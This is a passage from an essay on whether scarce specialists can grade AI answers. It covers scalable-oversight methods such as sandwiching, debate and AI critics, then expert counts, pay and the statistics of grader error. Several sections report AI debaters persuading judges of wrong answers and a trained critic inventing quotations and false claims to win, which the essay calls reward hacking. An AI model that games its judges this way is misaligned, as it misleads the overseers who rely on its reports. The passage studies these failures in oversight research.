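*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) uses simulated laboratories where the true answer is known but hidden from the AI. Of 126 sampled runs, 43 ended in a correct report and 69 in one labeled "plausible but wrong". The sample included extra failures by design, so it does not measure how often AI reports are wrong. Most of the failures were complete reports with a wrong conclusion, and only 14 were incomplete or missing. The label may overstate how convincing the wrong reports were, because a model assigned it to any report that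 contradicted the hidden truth, and no panel of scientists judged plausibility.

Readers may also be unable to tell which of two acceptable reports is better. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated AI analyses of gene activity in lung cancer. Their ratings of the same report differed by 0.67 points on average, while the two kinds of AI system differed by only 0.39. The sample was small, but a difference between systems is hard to trust when it is smaller than the difference between graders.

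Even when a report looks sound, someone still has to repeat at least the analyses its conclusion depends on. Software can do some of this. An automated audit in Google Research's *Science One Framework* compares the score an AI-written paper reports with the score from an independent rerun. This check could catch a made-up result or a mix-up like the one with the mice. It could not show that a one-point change in a lipid is too small to matter, and Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and significant.

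Checking a claim against new data is a stronger test than repeating the original analysis. In another run, Kosmos generated the hypothesis that certain neurons in aging mice lose proteins that keep a chemical "eat me" signal off the cell surface, so immune cells destroy the neurons. Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern, with smaller changes, in mouse data from a different laboratory. This supports the measurements behind the claim, but a laboratory experiment is needed to test whether immune cells destroy the neurons for this reason.

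## Non-experts who grade with help from AI

The strongest objection to the view that scarce experts limit how many answers a field can grade is that people from other fields may be able to grade reliably with help from AI. For example, a lipid biologist can judge whether a one-point change in a membrane lipid matters, but perhaps a programmer with a good AI assistant can too. The assistant could explain what the lipid does, find papers on how much it normally varies, and point out the weak step in an argument.

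Non-experts could plausibly grade with help from AI because recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one, and less experienced graders can already do part of the work unaided. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared 70 pairs of answers about medicines, each with one answer by a physician and one by a chatbot. All three preferred the physician's answer in at least 97% of the pairs. They agreed much less about mistakes. The expert found false information in 39 of the chatbot's answers, the beginner in 32 and the advanced evaluator in 23. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.94 for preferences and 0.49 for errors.

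Members of the public miss errors too. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people judged whether a chatbot's medical advice was accurate. One answer about chest pain was inaccurate, but only 42% said so, while 27% accepted it and the rest were neutral. AI assistance would have to help people like these find the errors.

### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed a way to test whether AI can make up for missing expertise. In this design, called "sandwiching", researchers pick a task on which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group then tries to match the judgment of the more capable one. For example, people who know little physics might try to train a model to answer physics questions as well as it would if physicists had trained it. They could use models that explain technical terms or summarize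 papers, or split a hard problem among many people.

A commenter on Cotra's post wanted the experts and their data to be completely absent from training, and Cotra agreed. Otherwise, a good result might come from the experts' knowledge rather than the method.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a repeatable procedure:

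1. Non-experts work with the model until they are confident that it performs the task well.
2. Experts, who have taken no part until then, check the result.
3. The researchers use what the experts find to improve the method, and try again.

The goal is a method that works the first time, so that people can use it where no expert is available to check.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified test of non-experts working with AI, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that range from high-school to professional level. Four people answered 100 questions while chatting with a model and another 100 without help or web access. They averaged 57% alone and 75% with the model. The model alone scored at most 66%. Combining the four people's assisted answers, weighted by confidence, raised the score to 78%. A committee of experts would score an estimated 90%.

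No experts took part, because the exam's answer key could replace them. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which could teach them when to trust the model. Graders in a field without an answer key would not get that feedback.

The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their errors. On 84 of the 100 questions, the combined answer had the highest possible confidence, yet 19% of those answers were wrong. Those wrong answers made up about 16 of the group's 22 errors, so an expert who reviewed only the less certain answers would have caught about six. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

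### How debate works

In a chat with one model, nobody has the job of pointing out its mistakes. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives that job to a second model. A typical debate has four steps:

1. A judge who knows less than the models receives a question and two possible answers. Each model defends one of them.
2. Both models write an opening argument at the same time.
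3. In later rounds, each model reads the other's arguments and tries to show what is wrong with them.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and chooses an answer.

The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If so, the judge would only need to recognize that one side had found a flaw the other could not explain away, rather than solve the problem.

Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. In most experiments the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time. This makes the single-adviser method easy to beat, so comparing debate with a judge who answers alone is a harder test.

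### The 2024 experiments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging results. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% after hearing from a single adviser and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

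These judges didn't have the text, but they had the skill to understand it. A grader who isn't a chemist may not have the skill to judge a chemistry answer even after reading the right page.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations with AI judges. In one version of GPQA, the debaters could quote the question writer's explanation of the correct answer, which the judge could not see. In the other, nobody had the explanation, and the debaters were simply more capable than the judge. Kenton and colleagues report results for groups of tasks, so the results for GPQA alone are hard to separate.

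When the debaters had a text hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than alone. Without a hidden text, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 improved, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and the weakest judge did better alone. Judges still did better with debate than with the single adviser.

The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their best judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case. A judge still needs enough skill to recognize a flaw after a debater points it out.

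### Why a quotation helps more than an argument

A judge can confirm a quotation without knowing the subject, because software can check whether the same words appear in the source. But if a debater says a reaction cannot happen at room temperature, a judge who isn't a chemist has to trust the debater or learn the chemistry.

Khan and colleagues gave AI judges only the debaters' quotations, only their arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it gave the debater with the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead the judges.

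An accurate quotation can still mislead. For the ampule question in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a debater could quote the one-hour limit in the pharmacy standard. The opponent could then quote the words that apply this limit to vials, and a careful judge with no training in pharmacy could probably see who was right. Debate should work well for that question but help less with the lipid question, where no single passage defines how large a difference must be to matter.

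Khan and colleagues recognize this limit. They expect useful debates to rely on evidence that a judge can verify, and they leave open whether their results extend to science questions that draw on a large literature. A strong model may also give correct answers that it cannot trace to any source.

### Tests on science and medicine in 2025 and 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about ten scientific and technological topics outside their expertise. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

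Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates, a statistically significant gain, while people who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started below 50%, so random guessing would also have improved its accuracy. It started that low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic.

The percentages are consistent with about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group. With 92 judges, the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it could be the result of guessing. The debate group's nine-point lead could also be due to chance.

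Carro and colleagues got better results by combining several people's answers after the debate. Votes weighted by confidence reached 65.3%, up from 45.8%. Discussion among the judges did not improve the results further.

These experiments are easier to compare by how much the help narrowed the gap between unaided judges and experts. Khan and colleagues calculate this as a fraction, dividing the judges' gain from the help by the experts' lead over unaided judges.

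| Experiment | Unaided | With help | Experts | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, chat with a model (Bowman and colleagues) | 57% | 75% | 90%, estimated | 55% |
| Hidden story, debate, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 88% | 89% or higher | 70% to 97% |
| Hidden story, debate, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 76% | 92.5% | About 60% |
| Science and technology, debate, human judges (Carro and colleagues) | 41% | 58% | 100%, assumed | 28% |

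The questions in the last row are much easier than those in GPQA, most of which non-experts got wrong even with full access to the web. For example, a short web search would correct one of the false beliefs, that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on much harder questions, using specialist biology tasks that included the Virology Capabilities Test, and let some of them use several leading models. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores for comparison, though the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

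Zhang's novices often scored lower with the models' help than the models did alone, so this result is weaker support for non-expert graders than it appears. Physicians with GPT-4 likewise scored below GPT-4 alone. A grader has to keep a model's right answers and catch its wrong ones, and someone who did that would outscore the model, as Bowman's participants did in 2022 by about ten points.

The comparison is imperfect because the novices were answering questions rather than grading finished answers, chose among several models of different strengths, and may not have asked for help in the best way. Still, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of novices in a physical laboratory, suggests a similar problem: novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong or incomplete reply, or to ask the right follow-up question.

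### How wrong arguments win

Relying on a single adviser is dangerous because a persuasive model can argue convincingly for any answer, including a wrong one. When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several arguments, judges became less accurate with a single adviser and more accurate with debate. Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. On questions without a hidden text, it chose correctly 84% of the time, but judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. Training on such judgments would reward the model for wrong answers as well as correct ones.

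Help from AI can also lead people to give up a correct belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who initially agreed with the scientific consensus, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a single AI adviser argued against their belief. Debate between two advisers caused fewer harmful changes of mind.

Adding more judges doesn't always solve the problem. Carro and colleagues formed panels of copies of the same AI model, told some to hold a true belief and others a false one, and let them discuss a debate. In panels of three, a judge that was alone in choosing the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that was alone in choosing the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges switched more often when they were wrong than when they were right.

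A critic that looks for errors in a proposed answer may be more useful than a full debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with weaker models as judges. In three of five model combinations, adding a critic raised the judges' macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points compared with a single adviser, mostly because the judges approved fewer wrong answers. One critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

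In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge verifies the critic's claims. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition matches what happened with quotations. On a programming problem, a critic can name an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through that case.

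Some criticisms of scientific work are just as easy to check. For example, one criticism in the study by Kim and colleagues came with a test for crashing the simulation program.

A critic can also win by making things up. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), models learned to debate mathematics problems before a deliberately weakened AI judge. The critic routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Software could catch the invented quotations, but a judge would need to be able to do the mathematics to catch a false claim about it.

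### Who checks the method

Researchers could measure these successes only because they already knew the right answers. Bowman and colleagues had an exam key, Khan and colleagues had answers from people who had read the stories, and Elasky and colleagues had tests for the programs. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examines how well people check facts with an AI assistant by comparing their verdicts with those of high-quality human raters. In a specialized field, the equivalent is a set of answers that experts have graded.

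That set could be much smaller than the full set of answers. Suppose non-experts with AI grade 90% of a field's answers correctly. Specialists would need to grade about 140 of the same answers to confirm that rate to within five percentage points. In the earlier example of a field with twelve qualified people, three half-hour readings of each answer would take 210 hours, compared with 750 hours to grade all 500 answers. The non-experts could then grade thousands more without further help from specialists.

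The saving shrinks if the purpose is to catch a good model's mistakes. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a sample of 140 contains only 14 wrong ones. Even if the non-experts caught all 14, they could still miss nearly one error in five across a larger set of answers. To find 140 wrong answers, specialists would have to grade about 1,400, which would take them about 2,100 hours, and they would have to grade more if the model made fewer errors.

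Researchers could insert errors instead, as Farrow and colleagues did with medical answers. This is cheaper, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes after being trained to satisfy its graders. Researchers still have to measure the rate in some way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers mathematical guarantees for a person who questions a model, but they depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. Anyone applying the guarantees has to supply both numbers for their own setting.

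Non-experts could use disagreement between models to decide which answers to send to a specialist, but this may work less well if the models confer first. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found that on medical questions, models agreed more after conferring, but their agreement became a worse guide to when a person should take over.

Sandwiching also requires experts who are better than the model, and some fields may no longer have them. In virology, o3 outscored nearly all the specialists it was compared with, so a single virologist's judgment would be a poor check on a non-expert's grading of o3's answers.

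If the same kinds of help worked in several fields and for people at different levels of ability, Cotra saw no particular reason for them to fail once a model became slightly better than the best humans. One commenter on Cotra's post was less hopeful and compared the problem to that of a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law. People have had centuries of practice with that problem, the commenter argued, yet an owner who knows the law still usually gets a much better contract than one who has to rely on a lawyer.

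The experiments so far do not show the consistency that Cotra's argument depends on. Debate worked well when judges could check quotations from a story, but much less well when they had to follow the reasoning themselves. Testing whether it works in virology would require specialists who can reliably identify the right answers, which individual virologists usually could not do on the Virology Capabilities Test.

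## How many experts there are and what their time costs

Universities in the United States awarded 58,131 research doctorates in 2024, including only 91 in virology, 85 in nuclear physics, 79 in algebra and number theory, and 53 in geochemistry. Organic chemistry, a large field by comparison, had 519. These counts come from *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*, by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a government agency.

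If 91 people a year earned a virology doctorate and all stayed in the field for 35 years, the US would have about 3,200 virologists. Many will have left for other work. Some people with broader degrees also study viruses, and another 282 doctorates that year were in "microbiology and immunology". Even counting them, a question about one family of viruses probably has far fewer than 3,000 qualified graders in the US.

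### Counting physicians

The US had 1,044,078 active physicians in 2025, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) in its *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026). Internal medicine is the largest specialty, with 120,342 active physicians in 2021, according to AAMC figures in *6 stats on the physician workforce* (Becker's Physician Leadership).

Two of the smallest specialties in the AAMC's data are clinical neurophysiology, which studies the electrical activity of the brain and nerves, and hospice and palliative medicine. Each had 0.8 active physicians per 100,000 people when the AAMC launched its online dashboard, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Active physicians per 100,000 people, ranked by specialty*. That is roughly 2,700 physicians each.

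AAMC's *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard* gives details only for specialties with more than 2,500 active physicians, so smaller specialties are harder to count. The alternative is certification records, which show who holds a specialist certificate but not whether they still practice. Becker's Hospital Review's *10 medical specialties with the most, fewest board certified physicians* lists 2,632 certified specialists in medical genetics and 2,627 in colon and rectal surgery around 2022.

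Official categories can also make a field look like it is dying out when its newer specialists are counted elsewhere. In 2025, 77.5% of physicians in "pulmonary disease" were 65 or older and only 0.5% were under 40. The AAMC explains that newer lung specialists train in "pulmonary critical care", a category that has largely replaced the old one.

### From a specialty to a single question

In medical genetics, for example, the number of experts shrinks quickly when a question requires more specific knowledge. The first figure below is the certification count above. The others come from the specialty's certifying board, the American Board of Medical Genetics and Genomics, in ABMGG (2026) and the *Cross-Certification Summary Of Diplomates* (2024).

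| Qualification | People in the US |
|---|---|
| Any certificate in medical genetics, about 2022 | 2,632 |
| Physicians ever certified in clinical genetics, 1982–2025 | 2,067 |
| Ever certified in medical biochemical genetics, 2001–2025 | 197 |
| Certified in genetics and internal medicine, 2024 | 110 |
| Certified in genetics and pathology, 2024 | 46 |
| Certified in genetics and ophthalmology, 2024 | 8 |
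| Certified in genetics and radiology, 2024 | 1 |

The board has certified only 2,067 clinical geneticists in its history, so at least 565 of the 2,632 must have a different specialty. Most of the others probably work in laboratories. A laboratory geneticist might be the best person to grade a question about interpreting a DNA test but a poor choice for one about treating a newborn.

Only 197 people have ever earned the certificate in medical biochemical genetics, which deals with inherited disorders of metabolism. Of these, 150 earned it in 2015 or later, so most are probably still working.

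A question about an inherited disease of the retina may call for expertise in both genetics and ophthalmology, and eight people held certificates in both. More than eight people could grade the question, because an ophthalmologist who has treated inherited eye diseases for 20 years could do so without a genetics certificate. They are still a tiny fraction of the country's ophthalmologists.

Language further reduces the number of available graders. In a multilingual test such as HealthBench, a grader needs to understand both the medicine and what the patient wrote. If one in twenty of the 197 biochemical geneticists could grade an answer in Portuguese, there would be about ten. According to Physics Today, arXiv, where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, now requires a full English version of every paper, partly to be fair to its moderators. Translation software makes this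 requirement easier to meet and could help graders too, but a mistranslated symptom or dose could change the correct grade.

Some specialists' knowledge is also out of date. The American Board of Medical Specialties counted 1,020,705 certified specialists in June 2026. Of these, 796,162, or 78%, were taking part in its program for keeping their knowledge current. At that rate, about two of the ten Portuguese-reading geneticists would be excluded. This is a rough estimate, because the program is voluntary for some older specialists, who may keep up without it.

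All these counts cover one country. Biochemistry is the same everywhere, so specialists elsewhere could grade many of the questions. HealthBench drew on physicians from 60 countries. Questions about local drugs, laws or treatment guidelines are harder for specialists abroad to grade.

### What AI companies pay for expert time

Most published prices for experts' time come from Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023 that recruits professionals to train and test models for clients such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Physicians on its projects write cases with reference answers and grade models' diagnostic reasoning. They also point out textbook advice that is wrong for the particular patient.

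In autumn 2026, Mercor offered generalist physicians $115 to $150 an hour, according to its listing *Physician (Generalist) is no longer accepting applications*. Mercor's *Medical Expert* listing offered $130 to $180 an hour to physicians with at least two years of clinical practice in the US. Most contracts for biotechnology scientists have paid $110 to $125, according to Mercor's *Medical Expert is no longer accepting applications*.

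Rarer skills can cost much more. Radiologists have earned up to $375 an hour, according to *A profile of Mercor*, a Ben's Bites summary of a *Financial Times* profile. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, found that median advertised rates for experts in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another in late 2026. Because that category combines three professions, the range is a poor guide to rates for physicians alone.

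Rates for scientists have changed little since GPQA paid its contributors nearly $100 an hour in 2023. At least 300 people earned $100 an hour for answering biology questions at PhD level, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. One question asked them to compare laboratory methods for testing how many DNA variants affect gene expression, and to choose the best one for a budget under $50,000. Each answer took about two hours.

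Whether these rates exceed a specialist's regular pay depends on the job. An internist who earns $280,000 for 2,000 hours a year makes $140 an hour, which is within Mercor's range for generalists. A radiologist earning $500,000 for the same hours makes $250 an hour, so only the highest rates would be a raise. A junior scientist earning $65,000 makes about $33 an hour and could more than triple that by grading. These salaries are illustrative round figures that leave out benefits, which contractors usually have to pay for themselves.

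### Whether pay has drawn in more specialists

Mercor paid about 30,000 people in early 2026, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor now advertises more than five million experts. That is about five times the number of certified medical specialists in the US, so the figure must cover many professions and probably includes people who signed up but never worked.

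Total pay is a better measure of how much work people do. The TechCrunch article *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* reported that Mercor was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day in autumn 2025. The later *Financial Times* profile put the total at about $2 million a day and the average rate at $95 an hour. By November 2026, Mercor reported paying more than $4 million a day, at an average of $90 an hour.

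At $95 an hour, $2 million a day buys about 21,000 hours of work, or 42 minutes for each of 30,000 people. At $90 an hour, $4 million a day buys about 44,000 hours. The amount of work has roughly doubled while the average rate has fallen slightly. If experts in general were scarce, the extra demand should have pushed the rate up, unless the work shifted toward lower-paid professions.

Generalist physicians do not seem to be scarce. Mercor keeps a standing pool of them and warns applicants that they may wait from a week to several months for a suitable project. But Mercor does not publish how many virologists or biochemical geneticists it has, so we cannot tell from its growth whether higher pay has attracted people from the smallest fields.

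### The cost of grading 10,000 answers

Suppose a developer wants specialists to grade 10,000 answers a year, with three graders per answer and 20 minutes per reading. The work would take 10,000 × 3 × ⅓, or 10,000 hours. At Mercor's rates for generalist physicians, it would cost $1.15 million to $1.5 million, around ten times the cost of producing GPQA. At the top rate for radiologists, it would cost $3.75 million. These figures exclude the recruiter's fee and any time spent settling disagreements.

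The fraction of a field's time this takes depends on how many people share the work. The table assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Who does the grading | Hours per person | Share of a working year | Answers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120,342 US internists | 5 minutes | 0.004% | Fewer than 1 |
| All 200 people in a small field | 50 | 2.5% | 150 |
| 20 willing people from that field | 500 | 25% | 1,500 |
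| 8 people with two rare certificates | 1,250 | 62.5% | 3,750 |

A developer that recruited one in every thousand internists would need about 83 hours a year from each. In a field of 200 specialists, about the size of medical biochemical genetics, the same work would take more than a week a year from every specialist. They are unlikely to all agree, and if one in ten did, each would have to spend three months a year on it.

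When a panel is small, each grader's mistakes also affect a larger share of the answers. With eight graders, each person reads 3,750 of the 10,000 answers, so one person's outdated belief can affect three-eighths of them. The same eight people may also have written the questions or checked the answer key, in which case the developer has nobody independent to ask.

The example covers only one developer. Ten developers with the same needs would require 100,000 hours, or a quarter of the working time in a field of 200 people. They could avoid much of the duplication by sharing answers and marks, but according to Advisor Perspectives, strict non-disclosure agreements cover Mercor's work. Two developers could pay the same specialist to grade nearly identical answers without knowing it.

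### Other demands on the same people

Scientists who could grade AI answers also review papers, usually without pay, and the number of papers is growing fast. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris attributes part of the recent growth to AI tools that make research faster, and says that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

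On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month. It describes the limit as a stopgap while it improves its moderation and works out what to expect from authors who use AI. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and the daily average rose only about 1%. At the pace of the previous two years it would have risen about 3%, so the cap may have slowed growth a little, though one month is weak evidence. The cap also doesn't limit how many people submit one or two papers each.

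Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on the volunteers' time, when it should depend on how much research is being done. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. Many of these papers may be good, but someone has to read them to judge their quality.

arXiv's moderators screen papers without reviewing them in depth. According to The Decoder, arXiv lacks the resources for thorough checks, so it now accepts computer science review articles only after peer review elsewhere. This passes the work to journals and conferences, which depend on many of the same specialists.

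arXiv received 19,794 more papers in September 2026 than in September 2024. If half of those extra papers went to journals or conferences, and each needed two reviewers who spent four hours each, reviewing them would take roughly 79,000 hours. That is almost eight times the expert time needed for a year of grading in the example above.

The number of specialists grows much more slowly. The US had 997,864 certified medical specialists in June 2024 (ABMS, 2024) and 1,020,705 two years later, an increase of 2.3%. The comparison is loose because arXiv mainly serves physics, mathematics and computer science, and few physicians review its papers. AI may also take over some of the reviewing, since scientists rated GPT-5.2's criticisms of papers highly.

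### Whether money can solve the shortage

AI companies can afford to pay far more for experts than they do now. The $1.5 million that physicians might cost in the example is less than half of what Mercor pays out in a day. For internal medicine and other large specialties, money probably solves the problem, because a developer needs only a tiny fraction of the available people and current rates already attract enough of them.

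A large enough budget could also cover a single project in a field of 200 specialists. If 20 of them each graded for 500 hours at $375 an hour, each would earn $187,500, and the project would cost $3.75 million. Some would surely accept that offer, though Rein's experience with GPQA suggests that the most expert would be the hardest to attract.

But the same 20 people could not do this for five companies, because the work would take each of them 2,500 hours, more than a full working year. Higher bids would then mostly decide which company got the graders. Higher bids might also persuade some of the other 180 to take part, but those people presumably value the money least or have the least time.

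Visa status can also rule out experts, whatever the pay. Mercor's physician listing excludes people on H-1B visas and those working under an extension of the US student visa for science graduates. If its listings for scientists have the same rule, many recent graduates may be unable to apply. In 2024, people on temporary visas earned 23 of the 91 doctorates in virology and 37 of the 79 in algebra and number theory.

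High pay could lead more people to train, but the effect would be slow. The number of residents and fellows, the physicians in specialist training, rose 34.7% in the US between 2015 and 2025, according to the AAMC. Genetics did not grow in the same way. Its board, which holds examinations every two years, certified 175 new specialists in 2015 and 177 in 2025. In medical biochemical genetics it certified 30 people in 2025, or about 15 a year. Even if higher pay doubled that number, the field would gain only about 15 extra specialists a year, after years of training.

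Mercor's chief executive told Advisor Perspectives that the company plans to increase its number of contractors "by many orders of magnitude". An increase of two orders of magnitude would mean three million people, about three times the number of certified medical specialists in the US. Mercor could reach that number by recruiting from other professions and countries, but this would not increase the total number of biochemical geneticists.

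In the smallest fields, grading also takes experts' time away from patients. The US has at most one certified biochemical geneticist for every 1.7 million people. Grading 10,000 answers a year would take the equivalent of five of them out of the clinic full time, unless they graded in the evenings and on weekends.

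## What the cases show about when a field becomes ungradable

A field as small as medical biochemical genetics could simply run out of graders. In the cases below, other problems usually came first.

| Case | Who graded the AI | Specialty match | Source of the reference answer | Agreement | AI compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | A program, using the key | Validators from the same field | The question's writer | 74% between validators and key | 96% against just under 70% (Diamond) |
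| Humanity's Last Exam | A program or model, using the key | Reviewers with graduate degrees, often in a different specialty | The question's writer | About 85% between later experts and key | No expert scores |
| HealthBench and HealthBench Professional | A model, checked against physicians on HealthBench | Unknown | Physicians' rubrics | 77.5% between physicians (HealthBench) | 59.0 against 43.7 (Professional) |
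| Boston emergency patients | Two internists | Close, since all the patients needed general medicine or intensive care | The same internists, from the full record | 54% exact agreement | 67% against 50% and 55% at triage |
| Microsoft's diagnostic system | A model, checked against physicians | Not reported | The published diagnosis | About 95% between model and physicians | 83% against 36% for physicians with references |
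| Kosmos research reports | Outside scientists | Experts, but the exact match is not reported | None | Not reported | No human reports for comparison |
| Non-experts helped by AI (2022 exam test) | Four non-experts | None, by design | An existing exam key | Not reported | At most 66% against an estimated 90% |

AI outscored the experts in four of the five cases that compared them, yet grading continued in all four. The graders had other help, such as a second specialist's check, a rubric that several physicians had reviewed, or a record of what later happened to the patient, so they did not have to produce better answers than the AI.

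The agreement rates are not directly comparable because the 54% rate includes only identical scores on a six-point scale, while HealthBench's physicians chose between "met" and "not met". Even so, agreement was highest where hospitals had already confirmed the diagnosis, usually with laboratory evidence.

### How grader error hides a real difference

Suppose a grader gives the wrong mark to a share e of answers, failing good ones as often as passing bad ones. If θ is the share of a system's answers that are really correct, its observed pass rate is

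(1 − e)θ + e(1 − θ) = e + (1 − 2e)θ

When graders misjudge correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, e, the gap between two systems' pass rates is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2e). At e = 0.25, systems that are right 60% and 64% of the time get pass rates of 55% and 57%, so a 4-point gap looks like 2 points.

A smaller gap takes more graded answers to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

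n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

graded answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the observed pass rates. Perfect graders would need about 2,300 answers per system to separate 60% from 64%. Graders with e = 0.25 would need about 9,700, or roughly four times as many.

Grading errors increase the number of answers needed more when scores are high. To distinguish a score of 92% from one of 96%, perfect graders would need about 550 answers per system, and the same imperfect graders would need about 7,900. Perfect graders would pass nearly every answer, so their marks would vary little by chance, but imperfect graders still add random errors.

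Real graders rarely make both kinds of error equally often. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a grader that passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of wrong ones. The measured accuracy gap between two systems is then 0.90 + 0.70 − 1, or 0.6, times the true gap. This grader overrates systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it.

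If these two rates are known, we can work back to the true accuracy:

true accuracy = (observed pass rate + share of wrong answers failed − 1) / (share of correct answers passed + share of wrong answers failed − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same correction, which dates from 1978. It restores the gap to its full size but magnifies the random error by the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the number of answers that need grading. It also requires answers with trusted marks. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, estimating a system's accuracy to within about five points takes roughly 200 such answers. They assume that people's marks are correct or that someone has settled any disagreements, which may not be possible in a field close to ungradable.

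*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a grader causes more trouble when its error rate depends on which system wrote the answer. Suppose two systems are each right 60% of the time, but one writes more persuasively. If the grader passes 30% of that system's wrong answers and 20% of the other's, the persuasive system appears to lead by 4 points. Grading more answers would only make this false lead look more certain.

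Agreement rates give a rough estimate of the graders' error rate, e. Two graders who err independently agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A is (1 − e)² + e². Solving for e gives the figures below. For scores near 50%, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 / (2A − 1).

| What the graders judged | Agreement | Implied e | A 4-point gap looks like | Answers needed, compared with perfect graders |
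|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis against a published one | 95.5% | 2% | 3.8 points | 1.1 times |
| HealthBench replies, no uncertainty in the question | 86.8% | 7% | 3.4 points | 1.4 times |
| HealthBench replies, missing or ambiguous information | 72.0% | 17% | 2.7 points | 2.3 times |
| Which of two AI research ideas is better | 56.8% | 32% | 1.5 points | 7.4 times |

An error rate (e) of 0.25 corresponds to 62.5% agreement between graders, which is lower than the agreement among HealthBench's physicians but higher than among the experts who compared research ideas. These estimates are optimistic because the formula assumes that graders make mistakes independently.

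### Why larger panels help less than expected

If each grader is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 84% of the time (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25). A majority of five is right 90% of the time, and a large enough panel would almost never be wrong.

Panels are still an inefficient way to compare two systems. In the example of 60% against 64%, the comparison requires about 9,700 readings per system with one grader per answer, about 15,100 with three, and about 18,800 with five. If there are plenty of questions, having each grader read different answers is better. Panels are more useful when each mark has to be right, as in an answer key.

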